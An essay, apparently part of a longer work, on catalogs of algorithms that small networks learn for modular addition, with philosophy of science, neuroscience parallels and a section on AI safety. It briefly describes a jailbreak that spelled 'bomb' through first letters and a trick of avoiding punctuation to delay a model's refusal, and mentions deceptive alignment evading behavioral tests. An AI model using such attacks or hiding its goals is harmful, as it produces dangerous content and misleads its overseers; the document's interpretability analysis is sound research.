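The permutation networks for which Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy close to 100% come closer to meeting all five conditions. Those proofs make it unlikely that an explanation missing from the catalog is better at the level of neurons, though a higher-level description of the same weights might still be better. But each proof applies only to the network whose weights it uses. Since the account did not fit 45 of the 100 networks, the probability that it fits a network trained from a new seed is only about 0.55 before anyone examines that network.

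## What a catalog explains by itself

Suppose researchers have a catalog for the 12-hour clock and a network that nobody has examined. No entry in the catalog explains that network yet. Many models in economics and biology are too simplified to describe any particular market or population, and philosophers disagree about whether such models explain anything. Several of their arguments also apply to catalogs.

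### Refuting claims about what must happen

In the 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling modeled housing segregation with two kinds of pieces on a checkerboard. A piece moves if too few of its neighbors are the same kind. The board tends to end up segregated even when the rule would let every piece stay in a mixed neighborhood. The model counted against a common belief among social scientists that only strong prejudice could produce segregation, even though it describes no actual city.

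The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that people can learn from what he calls minimal models, which don't resemble anything in the real world. On his account, someone learns from a model if it justifies a change in their confidence in a hypothesis. A model that shows a single credible possibility can justify less confidence in a hypothesis that something is necessary or impossible. Roberto Fumagalli, another philosopher, objects that a model with no established connection to the world cannot justify such a change.

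Fumagalli's objection is weaker against catalogs because the four neurons of algorithm B are themselves a network of the kind being studied, whereas a checkerboard only represents a city. We can check that the neurons add correctly by running them on all 144 sums.

A counterexample still has to match the claim it is meant to refute. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) gives weights that let squaring neurons get every sum right even though the neurons mix many frequencies. This refutes the claim that squaring neurons can only add if each has a single frequency. The weights did not have to come from a trained network, because the claim was about what any weights could do.

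The claim that networks always rediscover the familiar algorithm is about training, so hand-built weights cannot refute it. In describing the early findings, Morwani and colleagues wrote that training "consistently learns to execute a particular algorithm", though they also noted that Zhong and colleagues had found others. The counterexample was Model A, the trained network that Zhong and colleagues identified as a Pizza, and it counts only because they had good evidence about how it works. A catalog can therefore refute a claim about all trained networks before anyone examines the target network, but only if someone has already explained at least one other network.

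If Clock and Pizza are really one algorithm, part of this refutation disappears:

| Claim about modular addition | Clock and Pizza are separate entries | Discs and tori are separate entries | One shared template |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trained networks use Clock | false, because Model A uses Pizza | false, because even Model B is not a Clock | the template is too general to settle this |
| All trained networks use the same algorithm | false | false | no clear counterexample so far |

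The claim that networks always use Clock is false whether or not the catalog's entries are merged, and if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, Clock hardly ever occurs. The claim that there is always one algorithm is harder to refute, because a defender can switch to a more general description of the algorithm, such as the template that McCracken and colleagues proposed. But a more general description predicts less about any one network.

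### What every solution needs

In *Understanding with theoretical models*, Ylikoski and Aydinonat (2014) argue that philosophers misjudge Schelling's model when they consider it alone, because its value comes from its place in a cluster of related models that together provide a menu of possible explanations. They also distinguish a causal scenario, a particular story about how something could come about, from a causal mechanism scheme, a more abstract pattern. A scheme can improve people's understanding even if it is not the actual cause in a given case.

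Comparing the entries in a catalog can reveal what the task itself requires. For example, suppose a network adds a and b on a 12-hour clock, and each logit is just one number that depends on a plus another that depends on b. On this clock, 0 + 0 and 6 + 6 equal 0, while 0 + 6 and 6 + 0 equal 6. The logits for the answer 0 have the same total over the first two sums as over the other two, because in each pair a is 0 once and 6 once, and so is b. The same is true of the logits for the answer 6. But to get the first two sums right, the network must give the answer 0 the higher total, and to get the other two right, it must give the answer 6 the higher total. No network of this form can therefore get all four sums right.

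Every accurate network must therefore have a step in which the effect of a depends on b. Clock does this by multiplying, Pizza by taking absolute values, algorithm A by responding only to particular pairs, and algorithm B by checking whether the total has reached 12. We know this much about the unexamined network too, because the proof covers every network that gets all the sums right.

Other features are common without being necessary:

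| Feature | Does the task require it? | Trained networks examined so far |
|---|---|---|
| The effect of a depends on b | yes | all that get every sum right |
| Neurons compute waves | no, since A and B do not | a wide range of designs |
| Several frequencies vote on the answer | no | usual |
| Particular frequencies, such as 17 | no | vary with the seed |
| Discs instead of tori | no | vary with the design |

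The task explains why the effect of a depends on b. It can't explain why neurons compute waves, because algorithms A and B in the table solve the same task without them. That explanation must come from the network's design or training. This inference depends on the catalog including solutions that training has not produced, because waves would look necessary if it listed only trained networks.

Only the first row is based on a proof. The "no" answers are based on counterexamples, which are also conclusive, but the last column summarizes only the networks researchers happen to have studied.

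### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

Neuroscientists have built a much larger collection of possible solutions. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a circuit that controls part of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. A pacemaker group of neurons fires and inhibits two other groups, which then fire one after the other as they recover. This produces a repeating three-part rhythm.

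Their simplified model has one neuron for the pacemaker group, one for each type of follower, and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. Four synapses could each take five strengths, and the other three could each take six. Two neurons each came in five versions, and the third came in six. The team simulated all 20,250,000 combinations (5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6).

| Circuits | Number | Share of total |
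|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Neurons fire in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20.0% |
| All 15 measured features also fall within the range of real animals | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The 15 features included the length of each cycle and of each neuron's burst. The ranges came from recordings of 99 lobsters, so the simulation does not model crabs specifically.

The 452,516 successful circuits included every combination of neuron versions. Six of the seven synapses could have any strength the team tried, from zero to a level that almost completely controls the receiving neuron. The seventh, from the first follower to the second, was weak in 99.9% of the successful circuits, as it is in real animals. Like the table for modular addition, the simulation showed which features matter for success and which can vary.

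The results refute the claim that this model needs one precise setting to produce the rhythm. But part of the variety comes from how Prinz and colleagues chose their neurons. They accepted only followers that fire after inhibition, with a shorter delay for the first follower than for the second, so every version was already suited to its role. All the circuits also have the same possible connections, and their neurons produce the rhythm in broadly the same way. The database is therefore closer to a list of implementations, like the five runs of Nanda and colleagues that used different frequencies, than to a catalog of algorithms like A and B.

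Prinz and colleagues suggested that real animals might also vary considerably. Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether a database of models is adequate for finding out how real circuits are built. Their question is fair, because animals could all have nearly the same settings even if millions of other settings would work.

Goaillard et al. (2009) later measured two synapses, one membrane current and the activity of six ion channel genes in individual crabs, and found that these differed considerably between animals. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, says that many of the important quantities vary two- to sixfold.

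But Goaillard et al. also found strong correlations among their measurements, and between the measurements and the circuit's performance, so real circuits don't vary freely. A list of each synapse's range would miss these correlations, because two values may each be common and still never occur together. Prinz and colleagues had predicted that the rhythm would depend on combinations of values.

The differences also affect how circuits respond to disruption. Marder reports that crabs' circuits all cope well with large changes in conditions such as temperature and acidity, but that under extreme changes the rhythm breaks down differently in different animals. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* finds that, in another neural circuit, individuals respond differently to the same injury because their synapses differ.

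But results from one animal may not apply to another. *Synaptic Strengths Dominate Phasing of Motor Circuit* examines the circuit that controls a leech's heartbeat and concludes that the neurons' own electrical properties need not vary between animals. Differences between synapses have more effect on the timing in that circuit. The simulation showed what was possible in a model of one circuit, but learning what happens in crabs required measurements, and learning about leeches required separate work.

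### Whether possibilities give understanding

Some philosophers would deny that the simulation alone gave anyone an understanding of real crabs. Michael Strevens, for example, holds that people understand a phenomenon only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. On this view, someone who knows the whole catalog but hasn't examined the network doesn't understand why it gets 8 + 9 right.

Verreault-Julien disagrees with this requirement. One of his cases is the Hawk–Dove model, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Many animals hold back in fights with their own species, and biologists had often assumed that this restraint evolved because it benefits the species. The model showed that restraint could also benefit the individuals that practice it. Biologists credit the model with improving their understanding of animal conflict, even though it did not show that restraint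 had evolved this way in any given species. Verreault-Julien argues that a theory of understanding should not dismiss such judgments, because a theory that did so would have to count much of theoretical science as an illusion.

This appeal to scientists' judgment is not a strong argument by itself, because people, including experts, can feel that they understand something when they don't. A better argument is that it can be a fact that something is possible. Someone who knows that a network of this design could either store the table or subtract 12 can explain why a perfect score doesn't reveal the method, and can work out what would happen under each method if a neuron failed.

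*Understanding and how-possibly explanations*, which Verreault-Julien wrote with Grüne-Yanoff, argues that the two sides are closer than they seem. How-possibly explanations can be correct, and even the standard account allows that they may improve understanding. For catalogs, much of the dispute goes away once we specify what a person is supposed to understand. The catalog explains how networks of this design can add, but not how the unexamined network adds, and on that latter point Strevens's requirement seems right.

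### Just-so stories

Evolutionary models like Hawk–Dove are open to another objection. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin (1979) criticized colleagues who treated a trait as explained once they had thought of a plausible use for it. If evidence ruled out that use, these colleagues would think of another. Critics call such accounts just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales about how animals got their features.

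One of Gould and Lewontin's examples is the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. The animal may have used them to help it stand up, but that would not explain why they became small. They could have shrunk as a side effect of growth in the head and hind legs.

A catalog entry that only describes a possible algorithm largely escapes this objection. A reader can run the weights and count the wrong answers, which isn't possible with a story about an extinct animal. The old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston was also orderly, but phlogiston doesn't exist, so the theory doesn't describe a way anything could burn. An entry needs a working example to avoid the same problem.

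The objection becomes more serious when someone uses an entry to explain a trained network. A long catalog makes it easy to replace a failed explanation with another entry, and flexible entries make this even easier. For example, a mixture of Clock and Pizza in any proportion will fit more networks than either algorithm alone. An entry is more than a story about the target network if it predicts the result of a measurement that could have come out differently, and rival entries predict a different result. Several of the tests that Stander and colleagues used for coset circuits did not meet this standard, because networks that cannot contain exact coset circuits also passed them.

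Evidence that part of a network is useful does not show why it is there. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that accompanying pizzas form to help with nearly opposite pairs of numbers, and their ablation experiment suggests that accompanying pizzas do help early in training. But Yip and colleagues found a similar extra wave inside the same neurons as the main one, so the extra wave could instead be a side effect of how those neurons form. A direct test would be to leave the nearly opposite pairs out of the training data. If accompanying pizzas still formed in the same way, helping with those pairs could not be the reason they form.

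### Why training favors some entries

The catalog alone doesn't explain why trained neurons usually compute waves when stored tables would also work, which requires a theory of training. Two proofs, one about the best possible weights and one about how weights change during training, partly explain this for networks with squaring neurons.

Morwani and colleagues measured a network's margin as the right answer's smallest lead over the other answers on any pair of numbers. Doubling every weight in a squaring network multiplies all its logits by eight, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same total size. They measured that size by cubing the length of each neuron's weight vector and adding up the cubes.

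They proved that in a wide enough network with the largest possible margin, each neuron has a single frequency and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. The weights mentioned earlier, which mix frequencies and still get every sum right, have a smaller margin.

A simplified calculation shows why a single frequency is best. Each neuron has three lists of weights, for a, for b and for the answer. When the phases are aligned, the neuron's average contribution to the right answer is proportional to

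sum over all frequencies of (strength in the a list) × (strength in the b list) × (strength in the answer list)

Multiplying three strengths together makes the sum smaller whenever a neuron divides its weights among frequencies. Suppose each list has a Euclidean length of 1. If a neuron puts all its weight into one frequency, the sum is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it divides its weights equally between two, each strength is 1/√2, or about 0.71, so each product is about 0.35 and the sum is about 0.71. With an equal split among four frequencies, the sum falls to 0.50.

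An earlier theorem links the largest margin to training with a penalty on large weights. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the weights with the lowest possible penalized loss approach the largest margin. Morwani and colleagues make the stronger claim that training does not reach solutions with smaller margins. A squaring network they trained came close to the predicted maximum, which supports their claim, but the theorem doesn't rule out a training run getting stuck elsewhere.

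In 2026, He and colleagues proved that, under simplified training, each neuron settles on a single irreducible representation. They showed that each neuron's weights keep changing in the direction that increases a sum like the one above. For groups such as permutations, matrices replace the strengths at each frequency. Training could stop at many points, including some where a neuron mixes several representations. But those mixtures are unstable, like a ball balanced on a ridge, and the other unwanted stopping points require exact coincidences in the starting weights. With random starting weights, the probability of ending at any of these unwanted points is zero.

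This is close to what Dray called explaining why-necessarily, since it shows that the outcome had to happen, apart from cases with zero probability. But the explanation assumes that training uses the complete table, that the lengths of the weight lists are fixed, and that the logits are so small that the network hardly prefers any answer, which allows a simpler loss. He et al. prove that training with the simpler loss stays close to training with the real one for any fixed period, but their bound on the difference grows exponentially with time, and the main theorem is about what happens after unlimited time. For real training, the conclusion therefore still depends partly on experiments.

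Neurons of the right kind must also combine to give the right answer the highest logit. In a later stage of their analysis, He and colleagues fix the pattern of the weights and let only the logits grow. They prove that the loss then falls to zero if the neurons already meet this condition. They also prove that very wide networks meet it for addition with an odd modulus, but they have only experimental evidence for groups in which order matters, such as permutations.

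The theory also predicts a pattern that the basic Clock formula doesn't include. In a very wide network that uses the same input weights for both numbers, a and b, the wrong answers 2a and 2b should have higher logits than the other wrong answers. For 4 + 9 modulo 15, the right answer is 13, and these two wrong answers are 8 and 3. Their logits should each be half as far above those of the remaining answers as the logit for 13 is. Researchers can check for this pattern in a trained network, so the theory can help test a catalog entry as well as explain why it is common.

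Both proofs may help explain why one-layer networks learn every frequency if they receive the numbers directly, which McCracken and colleagues found but could not explain. The proofs cover networks of this kind, apart from the squaring, and both predict that every frequency will appear. They don't explain why Nanda and colleagues' transformers, which have a different design, used only three to five frequencies.

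The permutation experiments show why it isn't enough to know which solution is best. Representations with smaller matrices can reach higher values of He and colleagues' measure, but in their very wide networks this mattered less than the head start that larger representations had in the random starting weights. In narrower networks, the number of neurons each representation needs also matters. A theory of how often each entry occurs therefore has to include the starting weights and the network's width as well as the quality of each solution.

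## What a catalog is worth for AI safety

Someone who only needs correct sums modulo 59 doesn't need a catalog. There are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, and a computer can try them all in seconds. If every answer is right, it doesn't matter to that user whether the network runs Clock or Pizza. Further training could change the answers, but the user can quickly repeat the check.

Some tasks have too many inputs to test them all. There are a trillion pairs of numbers with up to six digits, and nobody can list every prompt that people might send to a language model. Testers have to rely on a sample, and two algorithms that agree on the sample may disagree on other inputs, so which one a model uses can matter for safety. A catalog could then help researchers decide what to look for inside a larger model and predict which inputs it will fail on. It could also help developers recognize that a retrained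 model may not work like the one they tested.

### Equally accurate networks with different rules

Similarly trained networks can contain different mechanisms and so behave differently in unusual cases, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026). Part of their evidence comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets.

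A network could get every training example right with either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket, so it accepts (()) and rejects )(. Every training example satisfied both rules or neither.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Li and colleagues then tested them on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every string, as the counting rule predicts, and 28 rejected at least 90% of them, as the nesting rule predicts. Another 18 judged these strings by their first bracket alone, although that method could not have given them 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. The other 158 followed none of these rules as closely.

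The researchers also tried to predict each network's rule from its activity on ordinary strings. They looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, single out the positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones up to that point. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the misnested strings. But about a third of the networks that rejected more than half had no such head, so not finding one is much weaker evidence about a network's rule.

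A network's training settings also help predict its rule. The table gives the probability that a predictor ranks a network that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, where 0.5 is chance:

| Predictor | Settings seen before | New settings |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Attention pattern | 0.85 | 0.73 |

Inspecting the network was therefore most useful when nobody had studied others trained in the same way.

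The networks must differ inside, because they gave different answers to the same strings. But Li and colleagues did not work out the steps by which any network applies its rule, and the attention pattern is not always one of those steps. One type of head was a sign of the nesting rule but worked against it. When the researchers forced networks with these heads to spread their attention evenly, the networks rejected more misnested strings. A signature can therefore support a good prediction without revealing the mechanism.

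Spreading attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had a large effect on misnested strings. The two effects were only weakly correlated. An ablation that seems harmless on familiar inputs may therefore remove something the network relies on for other inputs.

### Addition in language models

Addition is a good test of whether a catalog from small networks helps with larger ones, because several teams have studied it in some of the same language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models with six to eight billion weights on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B got 98.0%.

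They propose that all three models use a form of Clock, storing each number as a position on four circles and a line. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where a period is how far you have to count before you return to the same point. These periods suit the decimal system, whereas in small networks the frequencies vary with the random seed.

To test the account, the researchers changed GPT-J's internal state in the middle of a sum. For example, they could run the model on 20 + 5, replace its state for 20 with the state their formula gives for 30, and measure how much the logit for 35 rises. At the most effective layer, inserting the formula's state raised the logit of the new answer by 7.21 on average. Inserting the model's real state for the new number raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with the same number of terms as the formula raised it by only 3.09. This is strong evidence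 that GPT-J uses the circles.

There is less evidence about how the model combines a and b. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some layers of neurons build a position for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer, but they could not isolate the calculation that produces that position from a and b. Clock and Pizza differ at exactly this step, so the experiments support the claim that the model uses circles much better than the claim that it uses Clock. The evidence was also weaker for Llama, which the researchers suspect uses additional algorithms.

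Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two earlier Llama models and concluded instead that the models use a "bag of heuristics" and have no single algorithm for arithmetic. In the Llama model with eight billion weights, they found a circuit accounting for 96% of the model's performance on the four basic operations. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers were enough to keep performance high. Each neuron seemed to follow a simple rule, such as raising the logits of all answers between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction falls in that range. A program matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of rule.

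The program counted a neuron as matching a rule if the neuron's preferred prompts and the prompts covered by the rule overlapped by more than 60%, so many of the matches could be rough. The permutation networks raised another problem that also applies here, which is that patterns in single neurons did not show how the neurons worked together. Neurons that each follow a simple rule might still carry out an algorithm when their outputs are added together.

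### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B adds months as small modular-addition networks would suggest, by moving around a circle. The model does store the months on a circle, but when asked questions such as "what month is six months after August?", it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February.

The main evidence comes from transferring the model's internal state from a months question to an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model then gave the months question's total, or that total plus 100. It never answered with a month. It also distinguished between totals such as 9 and 21, which both correspond to September and which a calculation on a 12-month circle would have put at the same point.

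Broadly, this method is closer to the invented algorithm B, which adds in the ordinary way and then subtracts 12, than to Clock. The resemblance may not go further, because Feucht and colleagues did not study how the model converts 14 to February. But it is a reason for a catalog to include methods built by hand, since a list of only the algorithms found in small trained networks would have left out the general approach that Llama uses.

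The small networks were a better guide to how Llama adds 6 and 8. The team found 28 neurons in one layer that take part in ordinary addition, and most of them also help with months, weekdays and hours. Disabling the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in that layer lowered it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Goodfire, a company whose researchers took part in the study, explains that the model solves a small problem for each period at the same time. For 6 + 8, the sum is 0 modulo 2, 4 modulo 5 and 4 modulo 10. The remainder modulo 20 can then distinguish 14 from 4.

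This fits the template that McCracken and colleagues proposed, in which several circles each contribute to the choice of answer. It may also explain why the transferred state sometimes produced 114 instead of 14. All six periods divide 100, so the two numbers share a position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit in these questions because answering them never requires it.

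Unlike the neurons in the small networks, each neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities, which a single ReLU neuron cannot do. In one of the 28 neurons, the first quantity is large when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is large when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. This neuron looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics when examined alone, but together with the other neurons of period 5 it helps find the sum's position on a circle. The two accounts may therefore describe some of the same neurons at different levels, although nobody has shown this for the whole bag of heuristics.

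Parallel contributions to an answer also occur outside arithmetic. In a 2025 study in its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic gave its model Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt that spelled "bomb" with the first letters of a phrase and asked how to make one. Separate operations each promoted part of the word, but the model didn't combine their results internally, so nothing inside it represented "bomb" until it had written the word. As a result, it began to answer a request it would normally refuse. The resemblance to circles that jointly determine a sum is loose, but in both cases the full answer appears only when separate contributions add up at the output.

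### Several mechanisms for one task

A researcher who looks for one catalog entry per task may find a mixture and not notice. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed how this can happen by mixing addition problems with questions about which object is in which box. They ran a standard automated search for the circuit that Llama uses on the mixture, then scored it on each task, with 1 meaning that it performs as well as the full model:

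| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both, in equal parts | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The third circuit appears to succeed on both tasks. Its scores don't show that it combines two mechanisms, and we can tell only because the other two circuits fail to transfer.

The team then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote several versions of four tasks, found a circuit for each version in up to three models, and tested it on the other versions. In 43 of the 136 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did. The 86 are ambiguous because one version's mechanism may include the other's. The 7 are better evidence of different mechanisms, but none involve addition. In three of the five addition pairs, both circuits worked on the other version.

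Models from different families differ more clearly. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied four tasks in three language models that each use about a billion weights at a time. One task was the sentence completion in which John gives a drink to Mary. Xu selected attention heads by what they attend to, disabled them, and measured the change in accuracy in percentage points:

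| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Each model depends most on a different type of head. No two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same most important type with an effect of similar size. This makes the results sound more varied than they are, because heads that attend to the previous token were the most important type for OLMoE on three of the four tasks, though the sizes of their effects differed. The experiment identifies which heads matter but not which algorithm they carry out. It does show that a list of important heads from Pythia would be a poor guide to OLMo, where disabling the same type of head slightly improved accuracy.

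These studies give limited support to using small-network catalogs as a source of hypotheses. Circles and voting carried over to language models, while the modulus, the type of neuron and the important heads did not. General ideas from a catalog are safer to use than its detailed descriptions of parts.

### Predicting failures

Some mechanisms suggest where a model will go wrong, as the Pizza algorithm does for nearly opposite numbers. GPT-J's addition errors fit the account in which it represents numbers using circles and a line. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were exactly 10 too low and 27.9% were exactly 10 too high. Numbers that differ by 10 share a position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, so only the largest circle and the line distinguish them. Kantamneni and Tegmark first suspected that the model was failing to carry. But when the answer was 10 too low, the last digits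 were no more likely than in other cases to add up to more than 10. They now suspect the step that turns the position of the sum into an answer. They arrived at this explanation after seeing the errors, and it accounts for the size of the errors better than it predicts which sums will fail.

The study of months located a fault more precisely. Most of Llama's errors within one cycle occur when the answer passes the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. When Feucht and colleagues transferred the internal state from months questions the model had answered wrongly, they recovered the correct total in 63% of cases. So the model often adds correctly but fails to convert the total to the right month. A developer who knew this would test questions that run past December and would need to worry less about ordinary sums of the same size.

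Anthropic's researchers used a mechanism to predict a new failure. In the "bomb" example, Claude eventually stopped and refused, and their analysis suggested that starting a new sentence helped trigger the refusal. They predicted that asking Claude to avoid punctuation would delay the refusal, and when they tried it, the attack became somewhat more effective. They didn't use a catalog, but a catalog entry that allowed predictions like this would be valuable for safety.

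### Retrained models

Developers often replace a model with a newly trained version. What they learned about the old model may not apply to the new one, even if both pass the same tests. In the bracket networks, changing only the seed for the initial weights or for the order of the examples could change a network's rejection rate on misnested strings by more than 90 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary strings stayed almost the same.

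Li and colleagues note that random variation has less effect in larger models, though it does not disappear. So the danger may be smaller for a large language model than for a network with one to three layers. Two networks that behave differently are enough to show the danger, but a catalog adds a list of specific alternatives to test for after retraining.

Developers can also try to carry a mechanism they understand into a new model. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small model to add six-digit numbers and worked out its algorithm. They copied its weights into a larger model and trained that model on a mixture of 80% subtraction and 20% addition. The larger model was accurate, and it used the copied circuits for both operations. This is a more promising way to extend assurance to another model than training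 one from scratch and hoping it learns the same algorithm. But the later training could have changed the copied weights, so developers would still have to check that the circuit works as before.

### Whether a known mechanism can justify trust

Anthropic describes interpretability as a way to check whether a model has the right values and deserves trust. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, the philosophers Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue for looking inside models, using the example of a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model may score 95% on a medical test, but shortcuts can also produce high scores. The doctor could look up how the model did on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on the cause of the disease, which she is still trying to find. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that trust in a new case has to be based on something that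 stays the same from case to case, so she needs to know about the process that produces the model's answers.

The bracket experiment supports the first half of this argument, since 99% accuracy did not distinguish the networks that count from those that check nesting. The second half is harder to put into practice. Queloz and Beckmann stress that language models contain many parallel mechanisms, some more reliable than others. Besides containing a sound mechanism, a model must use it in the right cases, and other mechanisms must not override it. For example, the 18 networks that judged misnested strings by the first bracket had some method that worked on ordinary strings, but a cruder rule took over on unusual ones. A catalog entry can establish that an algorithm is sound, but the other conditions depend on the particular model.

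One objection is that the catalogs come from toy tasks. Some of their ideas did carry over to language models doing addition, which partly answers the objection. But those models are small by current standards, and addition is much simpler than most of what people now ask of AI systems.

A more serious objection is that catalogs leave out the algorithms people have most reason to fear. Barez and colleagues warn that standard behavioral tests can miss deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. No catalog of arithmetic algorithms includes deceptive alignment. The closest case in these experiments is the first-bracket rule, which had no visible effect on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues think it was left over from early training, so it is at most an example of a hidden rule, not deception.

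Catalogs can also omit algorithms because nobody recognizes them. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that transformers can do almost perfectly on bracket tasks with many different attention patterns, many of which have no obvious interpretation. Finding no match between a model and a list of dangerous algorithms is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

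Critics also worry that analysts will see only what is on their list. For example, an analyst who knew about Clock could easily have found Llama's circle of months, taken it as confirmation, and stopped. The circle is real, but Feucht and colleagues could not detect a circle for the answer at the point where the model adds. Biderman and colleagues point out that some interpretation methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have not learned anything. In their survey, Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability research.

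The months study also shows how to reduce this risk. It started from the hypothesis that small networks suggested and ran an experiment that could have supported or refuted it. If the model had added on a circle of months, it could not have distinguished 9 from 21. Biderman and colleagues recommend a similar test, using new inputs on which the proposed mechanism should still work but the likely shortcuts should fail. For a catalog, this means writing down, before examining the model's internals, what each entry predicts and which results would count against every entry.
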